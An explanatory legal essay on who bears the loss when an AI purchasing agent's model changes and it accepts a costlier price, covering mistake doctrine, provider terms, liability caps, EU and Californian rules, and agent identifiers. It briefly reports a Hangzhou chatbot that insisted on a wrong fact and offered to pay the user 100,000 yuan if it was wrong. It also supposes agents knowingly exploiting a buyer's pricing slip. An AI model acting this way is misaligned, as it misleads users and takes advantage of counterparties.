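Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity, the part of the law that lets judges relieve parties from unfair results. He thought a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would obviously have seen an error, because Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning. The majority gave the email no weight, since it showed only what Boonen knew after the trades. Mance thought it unjust for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as an error and could have returned without harm to itself or anyone else.

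The majority's reasoning on terms weakens the wholesaler's case if it complains that it expected the new model to bargain like the old one. That is a mistake about how its own software worked, which looks like an even weaker ground than a mistake about someone else's exchange. The wholesaler has a better case if its agent mistakenly wrote €5.50 instead of €0.55, because that error concerns the price itself. English courts have long allowed people to escape slips like this. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, and the buyer could not hold him to it because the buyer must have realised it was a mistake.

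### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". With a language model, nobody writes a line of code that produces €5.50, so there is no programmer in Boonen's position.

In the box case, the wholesaler made the mistake, and the outcome depends on what the supplier knew. The wholesaler's new model weights help explain the mistake, but they aren't evidence of whether the supplier noticed it. A court would have to look at the supplier's people and software to determine that.

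Suppose the supplier's agent proposed €5.50. The engineers who trained its model have never heard of either firm, so it makes little sense to treat their thoughts as the supplier's. It makes more sense to look at the supplier's own staff, who wrote the agent's instructions and run it. The Singapore majority was willing to consider the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. If the staff told the agent to try absurd prices in case a faulty buyer accepted one, the wholesaler should win even under the majority's test. If they told it only to get a good price, nobody at the supplier had anything like €5.50 in mind, and the wholesaler would probably lose. Under Mance's test, the wholesaler would escape the contract in both cases, because any box seller would recognise the price as an error.

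A later change to the supplier's model makes the majority's approach harder to use. The judgment quotes two commentators, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, who would count a programmer's earlier state of mind as long as the code has not since changed in a way inconsistent with it. New weights could easily be such a change. Suppose the supplier's staff tested its agent in March and saw it point out a buyer's mistake, but a new model introduced in August exploits such mistakes. The staff's intentions in March would then be weak evidence about a price the agent agreed in December. A court would have to ask what the staff learned after August, and they may have learned nothing.

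The supplier's logs may help, because many agents write working notes before they act, and those notes might include a remark that the buyer had probably misplaced a decimal point. If an AI agent's knowledge counts as its principal's, the supplier knew of the likely mistake. If the agent is only a tool, no person at the supplier knew, although the firm would struggle to justify benefiting from not reading its own logs.

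Article 8 makes it less important to find a person who knew, because it is enough that the supplier ought to have known. UNCITRAL refers to what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. If that situation includes having nobody to watch the messages, a firm that automates its sales could always say it had no way of knowing. The rule works only if the court imagines a person who had read the exchange, which brings it close to Mance's test.

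### Errors under American law

Section 10 of the uniform act covers errors, and Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002) reproduces it with the official comments. One rule protects humans who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. A shopper who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 from a seller's program can undo the order if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, the shopper must tell the seller promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

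This rule doesn't help the wholesaler, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and here a firm's own agent made the error. The official comment calls an electronic agent's mistake a "system error" and leaves it to any security procedure the parties have agreed on or to the general law of mistake.

Stern and Greenwood read the rule more broadly, as allowing customers to reverse purchases made by their own agents if the customers had no chance to correct them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. This reading would give consumers useful protection, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the section or the comment, so a deployer would be unwise to depend on it.

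Section 10's rule on security procedures could help either side. Suppose the two firms had agreed that each agent would repeat every new price in words before accepting it. If the supplier's agent skipped this step and the wholesaler's did not, the wholesaler could avoid the effect of an error in the messages that the step would have caught. If instead the wholesaler's new model had stopped repeating prices, only the supplier could use the rule.

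That leaves the law of mistake. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake matters enough, and the party does not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note about a conference in Texas.

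A price of €5.50 is like that note because the supplier can see the error in the message itself, but a price of €0.55 gives the supplier no sign of one. Agreeing to €0.55 may not even involve a mistake in the legal sense, since the Restatement defines a mistake as a belief that doesn't fit the facts, and a bad bargain can rest on accurate beliefs.

The harder issue for the wholesaler is who bears the risk. Under section 154, a party bears it if the contract assigns it to that party, if a court finds it reasonable to do so, or if the party knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A deployer that connects an untested model to its purchasing account fits the last description fairly well.

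For international contracts, the UNIDROIT Principles partly avoid the question of whose mind was mistaken. Article 3.2.3 treats an error in expressing or transmitting a statement as the mistake of the person it came from, so a misplaced decimal point would be the wholesaler's mistake even if nobody there held a false belief. Under article 3.2.2, the wholesaler could then avoid a seriously wrong price if the supplier ought to have noticed the error and fair dealing required it to speak up, or if the supplier had not yet acted in reliance on the price. The wholesaler would lose this right if it had been grossly negligent.

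Whichever law applies, the wholesaler should object as soon as a person sees the price. Stern and Greenwood point out that a customer who has the chance to correct an error but doesn't has arguably adopted the deal. Paying the first €55,000 invoice would weaken a later claim of mistake.

### A defence that the uniform act left out

A 1999 proposal might have given the wholesaler more protection. According to TinyFish, a working group sent the uniform act's drafters a preliminary memorandum proposing to treat an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The text that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in July 1999 does not list these defences. Other rules cover some of the same situations, since a thief's order is not the user's act and the law of mistake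 can deal with some malfunctions, but the act has no equivalent of the defence of unpredictable operation.

TinyFish's one-sentence summary doesn't define the phrase. The proposal probably looked more modest in 1999, when most electronic agents followed fixed rules and unpredictable behaviour was a sign that something had broken. A language model's answers are always somewhat unpredictable, so the defence could apply to nearly every contract an AI agent makes, including the original deal of 1 March, unless a court read it narrowly.

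### The chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has refused to enforce a promise that a chatbot made up. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus, insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, calling the chatbot's statement a binding "compensation promise", as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* recounts.

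The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the court found the chatbot's promise did not amount to legal intent. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* gives as further grounds that nobody had authorised the chatbot to make binding promises and that the user had not shown any harm.

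This ruling would do little to help the wholesaler. The developer had deployed its chatbot to answer questions, which had nothing to do with promising money, whereas the wholesaler deployed its agent to buy boxes and gave it a signing key. The ruling would be more useful if the agent had done something outside its job, such as betting the supplier €100,000 that its stock figures were correct.

### Strict responsibility or a way out

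The best argument for holding deployers to every deal is that they can test and limit their agents, while their counterparties can do neither. Ayres and Balkin argue that ignorance of what the agent was doing is no excuse, which leads to the same result. The Singapore majority added that traders who chose to deal through programs could have bargained for a right to review the results but chose not to. Quoine had posted a statement that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract.

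Deployers could also abuse a broad defence. If a deployer could reject any deal that its old model would not have made, it could keep the good deals and escape the bad ones by blaming the update. The supplier could not check this claim, because the deployer holds the records and the provider may have withdrawn the old model.

On the other hand, a rule with no way out treats software's mistakes more harshly than people's. If a purchasing officer had written €5.50 instead of €0.55, the supplier could not have snapped up the offer. It is odd to allow this just because software wrote and accepted the figure. Low and Mik, whom the Singapore judgment quotes, argue that if the law requires a human to know of the mistake at the moment of contracting, every firm that contracts through an algorithm escapes the doctrine. Mance also noted that fundamental errors can happen without anyone's fault, for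 example if a mouse eats through a cable.

TinyFish mentions the more radical view that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, may suit highly uncertain bargaining between agents better than contract law. A supplier would then find it much harder to know in advance whether it had a deal.

A narrow defence like the one in article 8 seems the best of these options. It burdens an honest supplier very little, because it applies only where the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong, and it gives the supplier a reason to have its own agent query strange prices. It also prevents most abuse, since a deployer can't escape an ordinary bad bargain by pointing to an update the supplier never heard about.

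### What the deployer knew about the update

Under article 8, whether anyone told the deployer about the new model affects only what the deployer could reasonably have expected. The guide allows a court to consider information the user received about the system's design and operation, though the guide acknowledges that the user may not have understood it.

| How the model changed | Effect on what the wholesaler could expect |
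|---|---|
| The wholesaler fine-tuned it | It chose the change and could have tested the result, so it has the weakest claim to surprise. |
| The provider announced a retirement and the wholesaler picked the successor | It had 60 days or so to find out how the successor bargains. |
| The wholesaler used an alias such as "latest" | It may not have known the date of the change, but it accepted that risk when it chose an alias. |
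| The wholesaler named a fixed version and the provider rerouted its requests without warning | It had good reason to expect the old behaviour, so it has the strongest claim to surprise. |

The last case should help the wholesaler, but not enough to undo the deal at €0.55. The supplier still had no reason to think the price was unexpected, and it should not lose the deal because the wholesaler's provider kept quiet. At €5.50 the supplier did have reason to think so, and the wholesaler should be able to undo the deal even if it had fine-tuned the model itself. It would not have expected to pay nearly 14 times the old price, unless it had ignored similar errors in its tests. What the wholesaler knew about the update matters most for prices in between, such as €1.10. At that price the supplier might have wondered whether something was wrong, and a court could reasonably decide either way on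 what the wholesaler should have expected.

The wholesaler would gain more by telling the supplier about the update than by not knowing about it. Suppose it had written to the supplier in June to say that it was trying a new model and did not expect to pay more than €0.50 a box. The supplier would then have known on 1 December that €0.55 was unexpected. The wholesaler would still have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the higher price, which would be difficult if it had never tested whether the new model kept to the limit.

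## Who pays when the provider changed the model?

The deployer usually pays. The wholesaler owes the supplier €0.55 a box no matter who changed the weights, so its only recourse is to try to recover the extra €22,500 from the company that made the change. Providers' standard terms make that difficult. California's new AI statute and the European Union's new product liability rules don't help much either, because the wholesaler has only lost money on a bad bargain.

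All of this assumes that the wholesaler buys access to the model directly from the provider. If it bought a ready-made agent from a software company, it probably has no contract with the provider and would have to claim against the software company. The provider's terms would then apply to any claim the software company made against the provider.

### What the standard terms allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive the service and its outputs "as is", with no warranty that the outputs are accurate. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic does not promise in these terms to keep serving a particular model version, and the 60 days' notice of a retirement comes from a separate schedule. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access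 if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for what the suspension costs the customer.

OpenAI promises slightly more. The May 2025 text of its services agreement lets OpenAI update its services periodically, but OpenAI must email the customer if an update materially reduces the services' functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and leaving takes another 30 days. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same right to leave in the version dated 1 January 2026.

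This right wouldn't help the wholesaler much. A successor that writes better code but negotiates worse has hardly lost functionality, so OpenAI might not have to email the wholesaler about the change. Leaving OpenAI doesn't undo a price that the agent has already accepted. And if the wholesaler had committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid part could fall due when it left.

The wholesaler's best argument under the agreement may rest on OpenAI's warranty that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described a dated version as fixed and OpenAI served different weights under that name, the wholesaler could claim a breach. It would have no such claim if its agent used an alias that the documentation said could point to a new version. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and may change them without notice, so a deployer that builds its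 agent on one has even less protection.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for transactions that its agentic features make on their behalf. These features include "dots", which users can give access, authority and instructions. Users must give suitable purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. A firm that builds its own agent on OpenAI's models is in much the same position, because the services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for its use of outputs.

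Google Cloud's terms set a longer notice period of 12 months before it discontinues any service or material functionality, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas. But Google Cloud sets retirement dates for individual models separately, so the 12 months probably applies to the service as a whole and not to each model in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also give their customers an indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders that the service or its outputs infringe their intellectual property, such as copyright. The supplier's demand for €0.55 a box is not an intellectual property claim, so the indemnity does not cover it. Even for copyright, Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's own modifications, and OpenAI excludes output from fine-tuning files that the customer had no right to use.

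Customers indemnify providers too. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer covers third-party claims against OpenAI related to applications the customer has built. If the supplier sued OpenAI because the wholesaler's agent had broken a deal, the wholesaler might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own.

### What a liability cap leaves of €22,500

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid them over 12 months. An agent that manages one supply contract may incur only small model fees, so the cap can be tiny compared with the value of the deals the agent makes. The monthly fees below are invented.

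| Monthly fee for the model | Cap after 12 months | Part of the €22,500 that stays with the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | €600 | €21,900 |
| €300 | €3,600 | €18,900 |
| €1,875 | €22,500 | Nothing |

The whole loss would fall under the cap only if the wholesaler spent nearly half as much on the model as it originally spent on boxes. The cap could also be lower than the table shows, because OpenAI counts the fees from the 12 months before the event that gave rise to the liability. If that event was the change in June and the wholesaler had become a customer in March, only about three months' fees would count, or €150 at the lowest rate.

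To recover anything up to the cap, the wholesaler must first prove that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty, and then that the terms don't exclude this kind of loss. Anthropic excludes indirect losses and lists "anticipated savings" among them. It would argue that the €22,500 is savings the wholesaler had expected from a better bargain. The wholesaler would reply that it actually pays this money to the supplier every month, so the loss is direct. If Anthropic won this argument, the wholesaler would recover nothing. OpenAI's exclusion mentions lost profits but not savings, so the wholesaler would have a somewhat better case against OpenAI.

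The amount of the loss could also be disputed. If the March model would have accepted €0.48, the change of model cost the wholesaler only €0.07 a box, or €10,500 over 15 months. The provider would also blame the September fine-tuning, which the wholesaler ordered. The wholesaler could test this by putting the December offer to the successor model without the fine-tuning, if the provider still offers that version. If that model refuses €0.55, the fine-tuning is the likelier cause, and the wholesaler is responsible for it.

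Courts don't always enforce such limits. OpenAI's terms lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and Anthropic's limits apply only as far as the law permits. Article 7.1.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles fits a change of model rather well. It stops a party from relying on a clause that limits its liability, or that lets it deliver something substantially different from what the other side reasonably expected, if relying on the clause would be grossly unfair. But Anthropic's terms are governed by Irish law for European customers and Californian law for most others, so the Principles would at best be persuasive. A business that paid €50 a month for a general-purpose model would also struggle to show that a €600 cap was grossly unfair.

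### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. In the box case, the provider developed the model, and the wholesaler used it and modified it by fine-tuning, so neither could plead that defense.

They could still blame each other, because the section allows evidence about causation, what the defendant could foresee and the comparative fault of anyone else. It also leaves every other defence in place.

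The bill began as a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence when it analysed the bill in June 2025 (*AB 316*, 2025). The committee cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The Senate clarified the point with amendments on 2 September 2025, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

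A plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, because the statute removes one defence without creating a new right to compensation. If the wholesaler sued the provider, the provider could not argue that the model had chosen €0.55 by itself. It could still argue that the wholesaler never tested the model or that nobody at the provider could have foreseen the effect on one firm's cardboard, and it could rely on the cap.

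The statute would make even less difference to the supplier's claim for the price. The supplier wants payment under a contract, and a court might not regard an unpaid invoice as a harm that an AI "caused". Even without the statute, the wholesaler loses the argument that its agent acted alone, because the law attributes the agent's acceptance to the wholesaler.

### Europe's new product liability rules

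By 9 December 2026, EU member states must have laws in place that apply the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers faulty software. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the maker's servers, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

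Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that remains within the manufacturer's control. If an update is large enough to count as a substantial modification, the product counts as newly supplied on the date of the update, so an older model could come under the new rules.

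None of this helps the wholesaler. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to human beings, and the wholesaler is a company. Article 6 covers only death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data not used for professional purposes. Paying too much for boxes is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any injury or damage to property, which the directive doesn't cover. A sole trader who overpaid would satisfy article 5 but still fail under article 6. A product is also defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and an agent that bargains badly isn't unsafe in that sense.

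The result would be different if an update caused a household agent to turn off the heating in winter and the pipes burst. The homeowner could claim for the damage, and the manufacturer could not rely on a cap, because article 15 forbids limiting this liability by contract.

Consumers who lose only money are no better off than the wholesaler. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against physical harm with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

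A deployer can also be liable as a manufacturer. Under article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Fine-tuning an open model on the deployer's own servers could qualify if it creates new dangers the original manufacturer had not foreseen. Fine-tuning through the provider's own service is less likely to qualify, because a modification the manufacturer authorises remains within its control. But a firm that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if it never changes the weights.

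### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a provider

Fine-tuning can also change a firm's position under the EU AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that make and use AI. Many of those duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a firm that modifies such a model may become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm crosses the threshold for this if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

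A customer often can't find out how much computing power that was. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a short piece of text. If the wholesaler fine-tuned a model with 10 billion weights on 10 million tokens of old purchasing emails, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is about 55,000 times higher. A firm that crossed it would have to document its changes and the data it used, but would not take over the duties for the original model.

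The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule has no computing-power threshold. Buying cardboard isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but a wholesaler that retrained its purchasing agent to rank job applicants could come under the rule.

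The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 gave the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, without changing their main duties. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) gives an amended timetable under which the whole Act takes effect only in 2028. The one-third threshold is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. A firm planning an unusually large training run should check the current figure.

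Whether the wholesaler counts as a provider under the Act has little bearing on the €22,500. Provider status determines the wholesaler's obligations to regulators, but it doesn't strengthen the supplier's claim to the price or entitle the wholesaler to a refund.

### Who ought to bear the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with deployers starts with their choice to delegate. The wholesaler let software agree prices without a person checking them. It knew what was at stake, while the provider, which handles requests from many customers, had no reason to know that one message about cardboard would cost €22,500. The wholesaler could also have set a price limit in its own systems at almost no cost.

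The wholesaler also keeps any gains. If the successor model had negotiated a price of €0.35 with the supplier, the wholesaler would have saved €7,500 over the remaining 15 months and owed none of it to the provider. A provider that had to refund bad bargains without sharing in the good ones would raise its prices, so careful deployers would help pay for the losses of careless ones.

On the other side, providers control the change and see it first. They choose the date and can compare the old and new models before any customer can. They can test whether the new model keeps to a stated price limit as reliably as the old one did, though they can't test how it will buy cardboard. The California committee made a general version of this argument, noting that potential liability gives companies a financial reason to invest in testing. The argument is strongest when a provider reroutes requests to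 a different model without warning, because the deployer then can't test that model before the agent's next deal.

It seems fairest to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it in time. If the provider announced the retirement 60 days ahead and the wholesaler chose the successor, the wholesaler should pay. If the provider promised a fixed version and silently served another on 30 November, the provider should pay, because the agent committed the wholesaler to the new price the next day, leaving it little time to notice the change. A silent change in June is harder to decide, because the wholesaler then had more than five months of orders and invoices in which to notice that its agent was behaving differently.

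European politicians are also debating who should be responsible for harm caused by AI in general. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that when the European Parliament debated the subject in October 2026, Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

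The charger is a good comparison for the burst pipes but a poor one for the boxes, because everyone agrees that a charger shouldn't explode, whereas €0.55 may be a fair price for a box. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside contract, so reviving it would probably not help the wholesaler recover its money either.

### Fixed versions and testing before a switch

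Deployers with some bargaining power can ask the provider to pin a version, which means serving the same weights under the same name until an agreed date. Choosing an exact model name isn't enough, because the provider can still reroute requests, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The contract should also require requests to fail once the version is no longer available. The wholesaler would then have to make some phone calls, but that is better than letting an agent with unfamiliar weights carry on, since it can commit the wholesaler to 15 months of higher prices.

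A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers has more control over the model, because nobody else can change the weights. But it has to maintain the system itself, and it may have no provider to claim against if the model goes wrong.

Pinning only postpones a change of model, so notice is most useful if it comes before the switch and the provider keeps both versions available for a while. The wholesaler can then test both models on the same offers, with the same instructions and tools, and compare the prices each accepts and how often each breaks the limit. The test should include ordinary offers, prices just above the limit and obvious slips such as €5.50.

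Small tests miss rare faults. If the new model breaks the limit in one deal out of 100, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing a test of 50 offers without a mistake. Testing it on about 300 offers reduces that chance to 5 per cent. After the test, the new model can draft replies for a few weeks without sending them, while the old model or an employee does the buying. It should get the signing key only after this trial. The wholesaler should repeat the test after fine-tuning, which in the box case means in June and again in September.

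A contract can also change who pays when these precautions fail. The wholesaler could ask the provider to remove the cap on its liability if it changes a fixed version without notice, or to replace the cap with a set sum such as €50,000. The clause should also list overpayment as a direct loss, so that the provider can't call it a lost saving. A customer that pays €50 a month is unlikely to get these terms from a large provider. It has a better chance with a smaller software company that resells the model and wants the customer's business. That company would owe its customer more than it could recover from the provider, and would probably charge for the difference.

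### Insurance

Ordinary business policies are poorly suited to covering the loss on the boxes. Liability insurance covers other people's compensation claims against the firm, but the wholesaler is losing money on its own purchases. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks, lost data and systems that stop working, and the wholesaler's agent was working normally.

The wholesaler would need cover for financial losses caused by its own agent's errors, and the policy would have to define an error. If the agent broke a written limit of €0.50, the error would be fairly easy to prove. If its instructions were only to get a sensible price, the insurer could argue that €0.55 was just a bad deal.

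The wholesaler should also check which model the policy covers. If the policy names a version, a new model may fall outside it. If the policy requires the wholesaler to report important changes, an update it doesn't know about could put it in breach. A safer policy would cover the purchasing agent whatever model it uses, and require the wholesaler to report only the changes it knows about.

Whether such a policy is worth buying depends on how often model changes cause losses. If one change in 200 led to a €22,500 loss, the average cost would be €112.50 per change. A firm that could survive the occasional loss might do better to spend the money on testing.

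## Which identifiers survive an update?

An agent identifier is a name, number or cryptographic key that identifies a particular agent and leads to information about it. Whether it survives an update depends on what it refers to. A code computed from the model's weights changes whenever the weights do, while a key held by the deployer stays the same when the software changes. The box supplier could use both kinds of identifier, because it wants to know that its buyer in December is the firm it has been invoicing since March, and it may also want to know if the software that agrees the prices has changed.

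The law attributes the agent's acts to the wholesaler whatever name the agent goes by, so an identifier doesn't affect who owes the money. But a good identifier lets the supplier notice a change before relying on a new price.

### An ID for each session

Chan, Kolt and colleagues made the first detailed proposal for AI identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They noted that an aircraft's tail number lets people look up its maintenance and incident history, and that a manufacturer can use a serial number to recall a faulty product. AI agents had nothing comparable. An access token identifies a user or device to only one service, and anyone can copy a model's name into a message.

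Their ID has an identifier and a set of attributes, which can be any information useful to someone dealing with the agent, such as test results, past incidents or the deployer's name. The identifier refers to an instance, which for them is roughly one chat session. An investigator may need to tell apart two sessions that run on the same weights, because they can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

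In the simplest version, the identifier has a system number, shared by all sessions of a system, followed by an instance number unique to each session. If the underlying model changes, the system number changes too. A fine-tuned system also gets a new system number, with a link to the original's. By December the wholesaler's agent would therefore have had at least three system numbers (for the March model, the successor and the fine-tuned successor) and perhaps thousands of instance numbers. To tell that they all belonged to one customer, the supplier would have to follow the links or look for the wholesaler's name among the attributes.

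A deployer has little reason to show an ID unless someone asks for it. Chan and colleagues expected the demand to come from governments, online services and businesses that deal with agents. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large payment. A service could limit requests from agents without an ID, and large companies could refuse to deal with those agents, much as web browsers warn people about sites without a valid security certificate.

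Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several AI companies. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent, the police can trace the calls back to the first agent and its user. They conceded that the police might manage this without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

Before relying on an ID, a supplier would need to know that nobody altered it in transit, that it came from the issuer it names, that it belongs to the agent instance the supplier is dealing with, and that the issuer is trustworthy. Digital signatures and similar tools can establish most of this, but not whether the issuer is trustworthy. Know-your-agent schemes try to address that by checking who stands behind an agent.

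Chan and colleagues also listed risks of the idea. A thief could use someone else's ID and cast suspicion on an innocent person. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so they could be locked out of services. A long-lasting ID lets companies build a profile of its user, as cookies do. The information behind an ID can also be out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing its risks and tests. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and opposed shutting out agents that had no ID.

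### What an identifier can refer to

A session may last only minutes, so it is a poor way to identify the agent that signed a 24-month contract. Four other candidates are more durable: the weights, the model's name, the deployer's key and a registry entry.

A digest, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute one by running the file of weights through a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code. If one weight out of 10 billion changes, about half of the digest's bits change. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest.

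This makes a digest too exact for some purposes. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded copy has a new digest even if it buys boxes just as well. Saving the same numbers in another file format changes the digest too. But the digest covers only the weights, so an employee could rewrite the instructions to raise the agent's price limit from €0.50 to €5 without changing the digest.

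As Google's rerouting showed, a provider can put different weights behind a model name, even one that is not an alias. Many customers also use the same model, so if the supplier knew only that its buyer ran on Claude Sonnet 4, it could not tell the wholesaler from any other firm that used it.

The deployer's key is a pair of keys. The wholesaler keeps the private key secret and gives the supplier the public one. When the agent accepts a price, the wholesaler's software computes a digest of the message and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The supplier checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. This calculation doesn't use the model's weights, so the identifier survives any change of model. But replacing the keys changes the identifier, and careful firms replace their keys regularly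 as well as after a theft.

The fourth possibility is a registry name with successor records. The agent gets a permanent name in a register run by an outside organisation or the wholesaler. The register lists dated records under that name, each giving the agent's model, any fine-tuning, the version of its instructions and its current public key. When one of these changes, the wholesaler adds a signed record and leaves the old ones alone. Each record also contains a digest of the previous one. If someone later rewrites the June record, its digest will no longer match the copy in the September record, and anyone who compares the two can see that something is wrong.

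### The same agent from March to December

Suppose the box agent went through three changes besides those in June and September. In April the provider updated the weights without changing the model's name, in October the wholesaler raised the price limit, and in November the wholesaler started a second copy of the agent.

| Event | Digest of the weights | Model name or alias | Wholesaler's key | Registry name with successor records |
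|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider updates the model in April | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Name stays; new record if the wholesaler learns of the update |
| Provider retires the model in June | Changes when the successor takes over | A fixed name changes; an alias may stay | Stays the same | Name stays; new record gives the successor |
| Wholesaler fine-tunes the successor in September | Changes | Usually changes, since the fine-tuned model gets its own name | Stays the same | Name stays; new record describes the fine-tuning |
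| Wholesaler changes the instructions in October | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Name stays; new record gives the new version of the instructions |
| Wholesaler starts a second copy in November | Same for both copies | Same for both copies | Same for both, unless each gets its own key | Same name for both; a record can give each copy its own number |

If a supplier's system accepted orders only from an agent whose weights matched the 1 March digest, it would reject every order after the April update, although the wholesaler was still bound to buy 10,000 boxes a month. The wholesaler could report each new digest, but the supplier would need another way to check that the report came from the wholesaler, because the new digest has no visible relation to the old one.

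The supplier has the opposite problem with the key, which stays the same when the agent changes. The acceptance of €0.40 on 1 March and the acceptance of €0.55 on 1 December both have valid signatures from the same key. The signatures don't show that the agent's weights changed three times between those dates and its instructions once. This hardly matters for sending an invoice, but it matters a good deal if the contract suspends the agent's power to agree new terms until the wholesaler has tested a new version, since the supplier can't tell that the clause applies.

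None of the first three identifiers reliably distinguishes two copies of the agent. If both copies accept a price on the same morning, the supplier sees the same model name and the same key twice. It might take the second acceptance for a duplicate of the first, or treat it as a separate order and deliver 20,000 boxes. A separate key or number for each copy would prevent this, though both acceptances would still be the wholesaler's.

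### A lasting name with a dated record

The registry name stays with the agent, and separate records show what the agent consists of at any given time. The name therefore survives each change without hiding it.

In the box example, the message of 1 December would include the agent's name, the number of its current record and a signature. The supplier's software would look up the name and check the signature against the public key in that record. It would then detect that the agent had moved from record 1 to record 5 since the contract began. If the contract had a testing clause, the software could go on accepting orders at €0.40 and hold back the new price until the wholesaler confirmed its test. The record number has to be part of the signed message because otherwise the supplier could find out which record is current, but not which one applied when the agent signed.

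Other information about the agent should be attached to either the name or a particular record. The wholesaler's history of paying on time belongs with the name, since the same firm paid throughout. If an outside tester found in March that the agent never exceeded its price limit, that result belongs with record 1 and is weak evidence about record 5. Attaching it to the name would credit a new model with its predecessor's test results.

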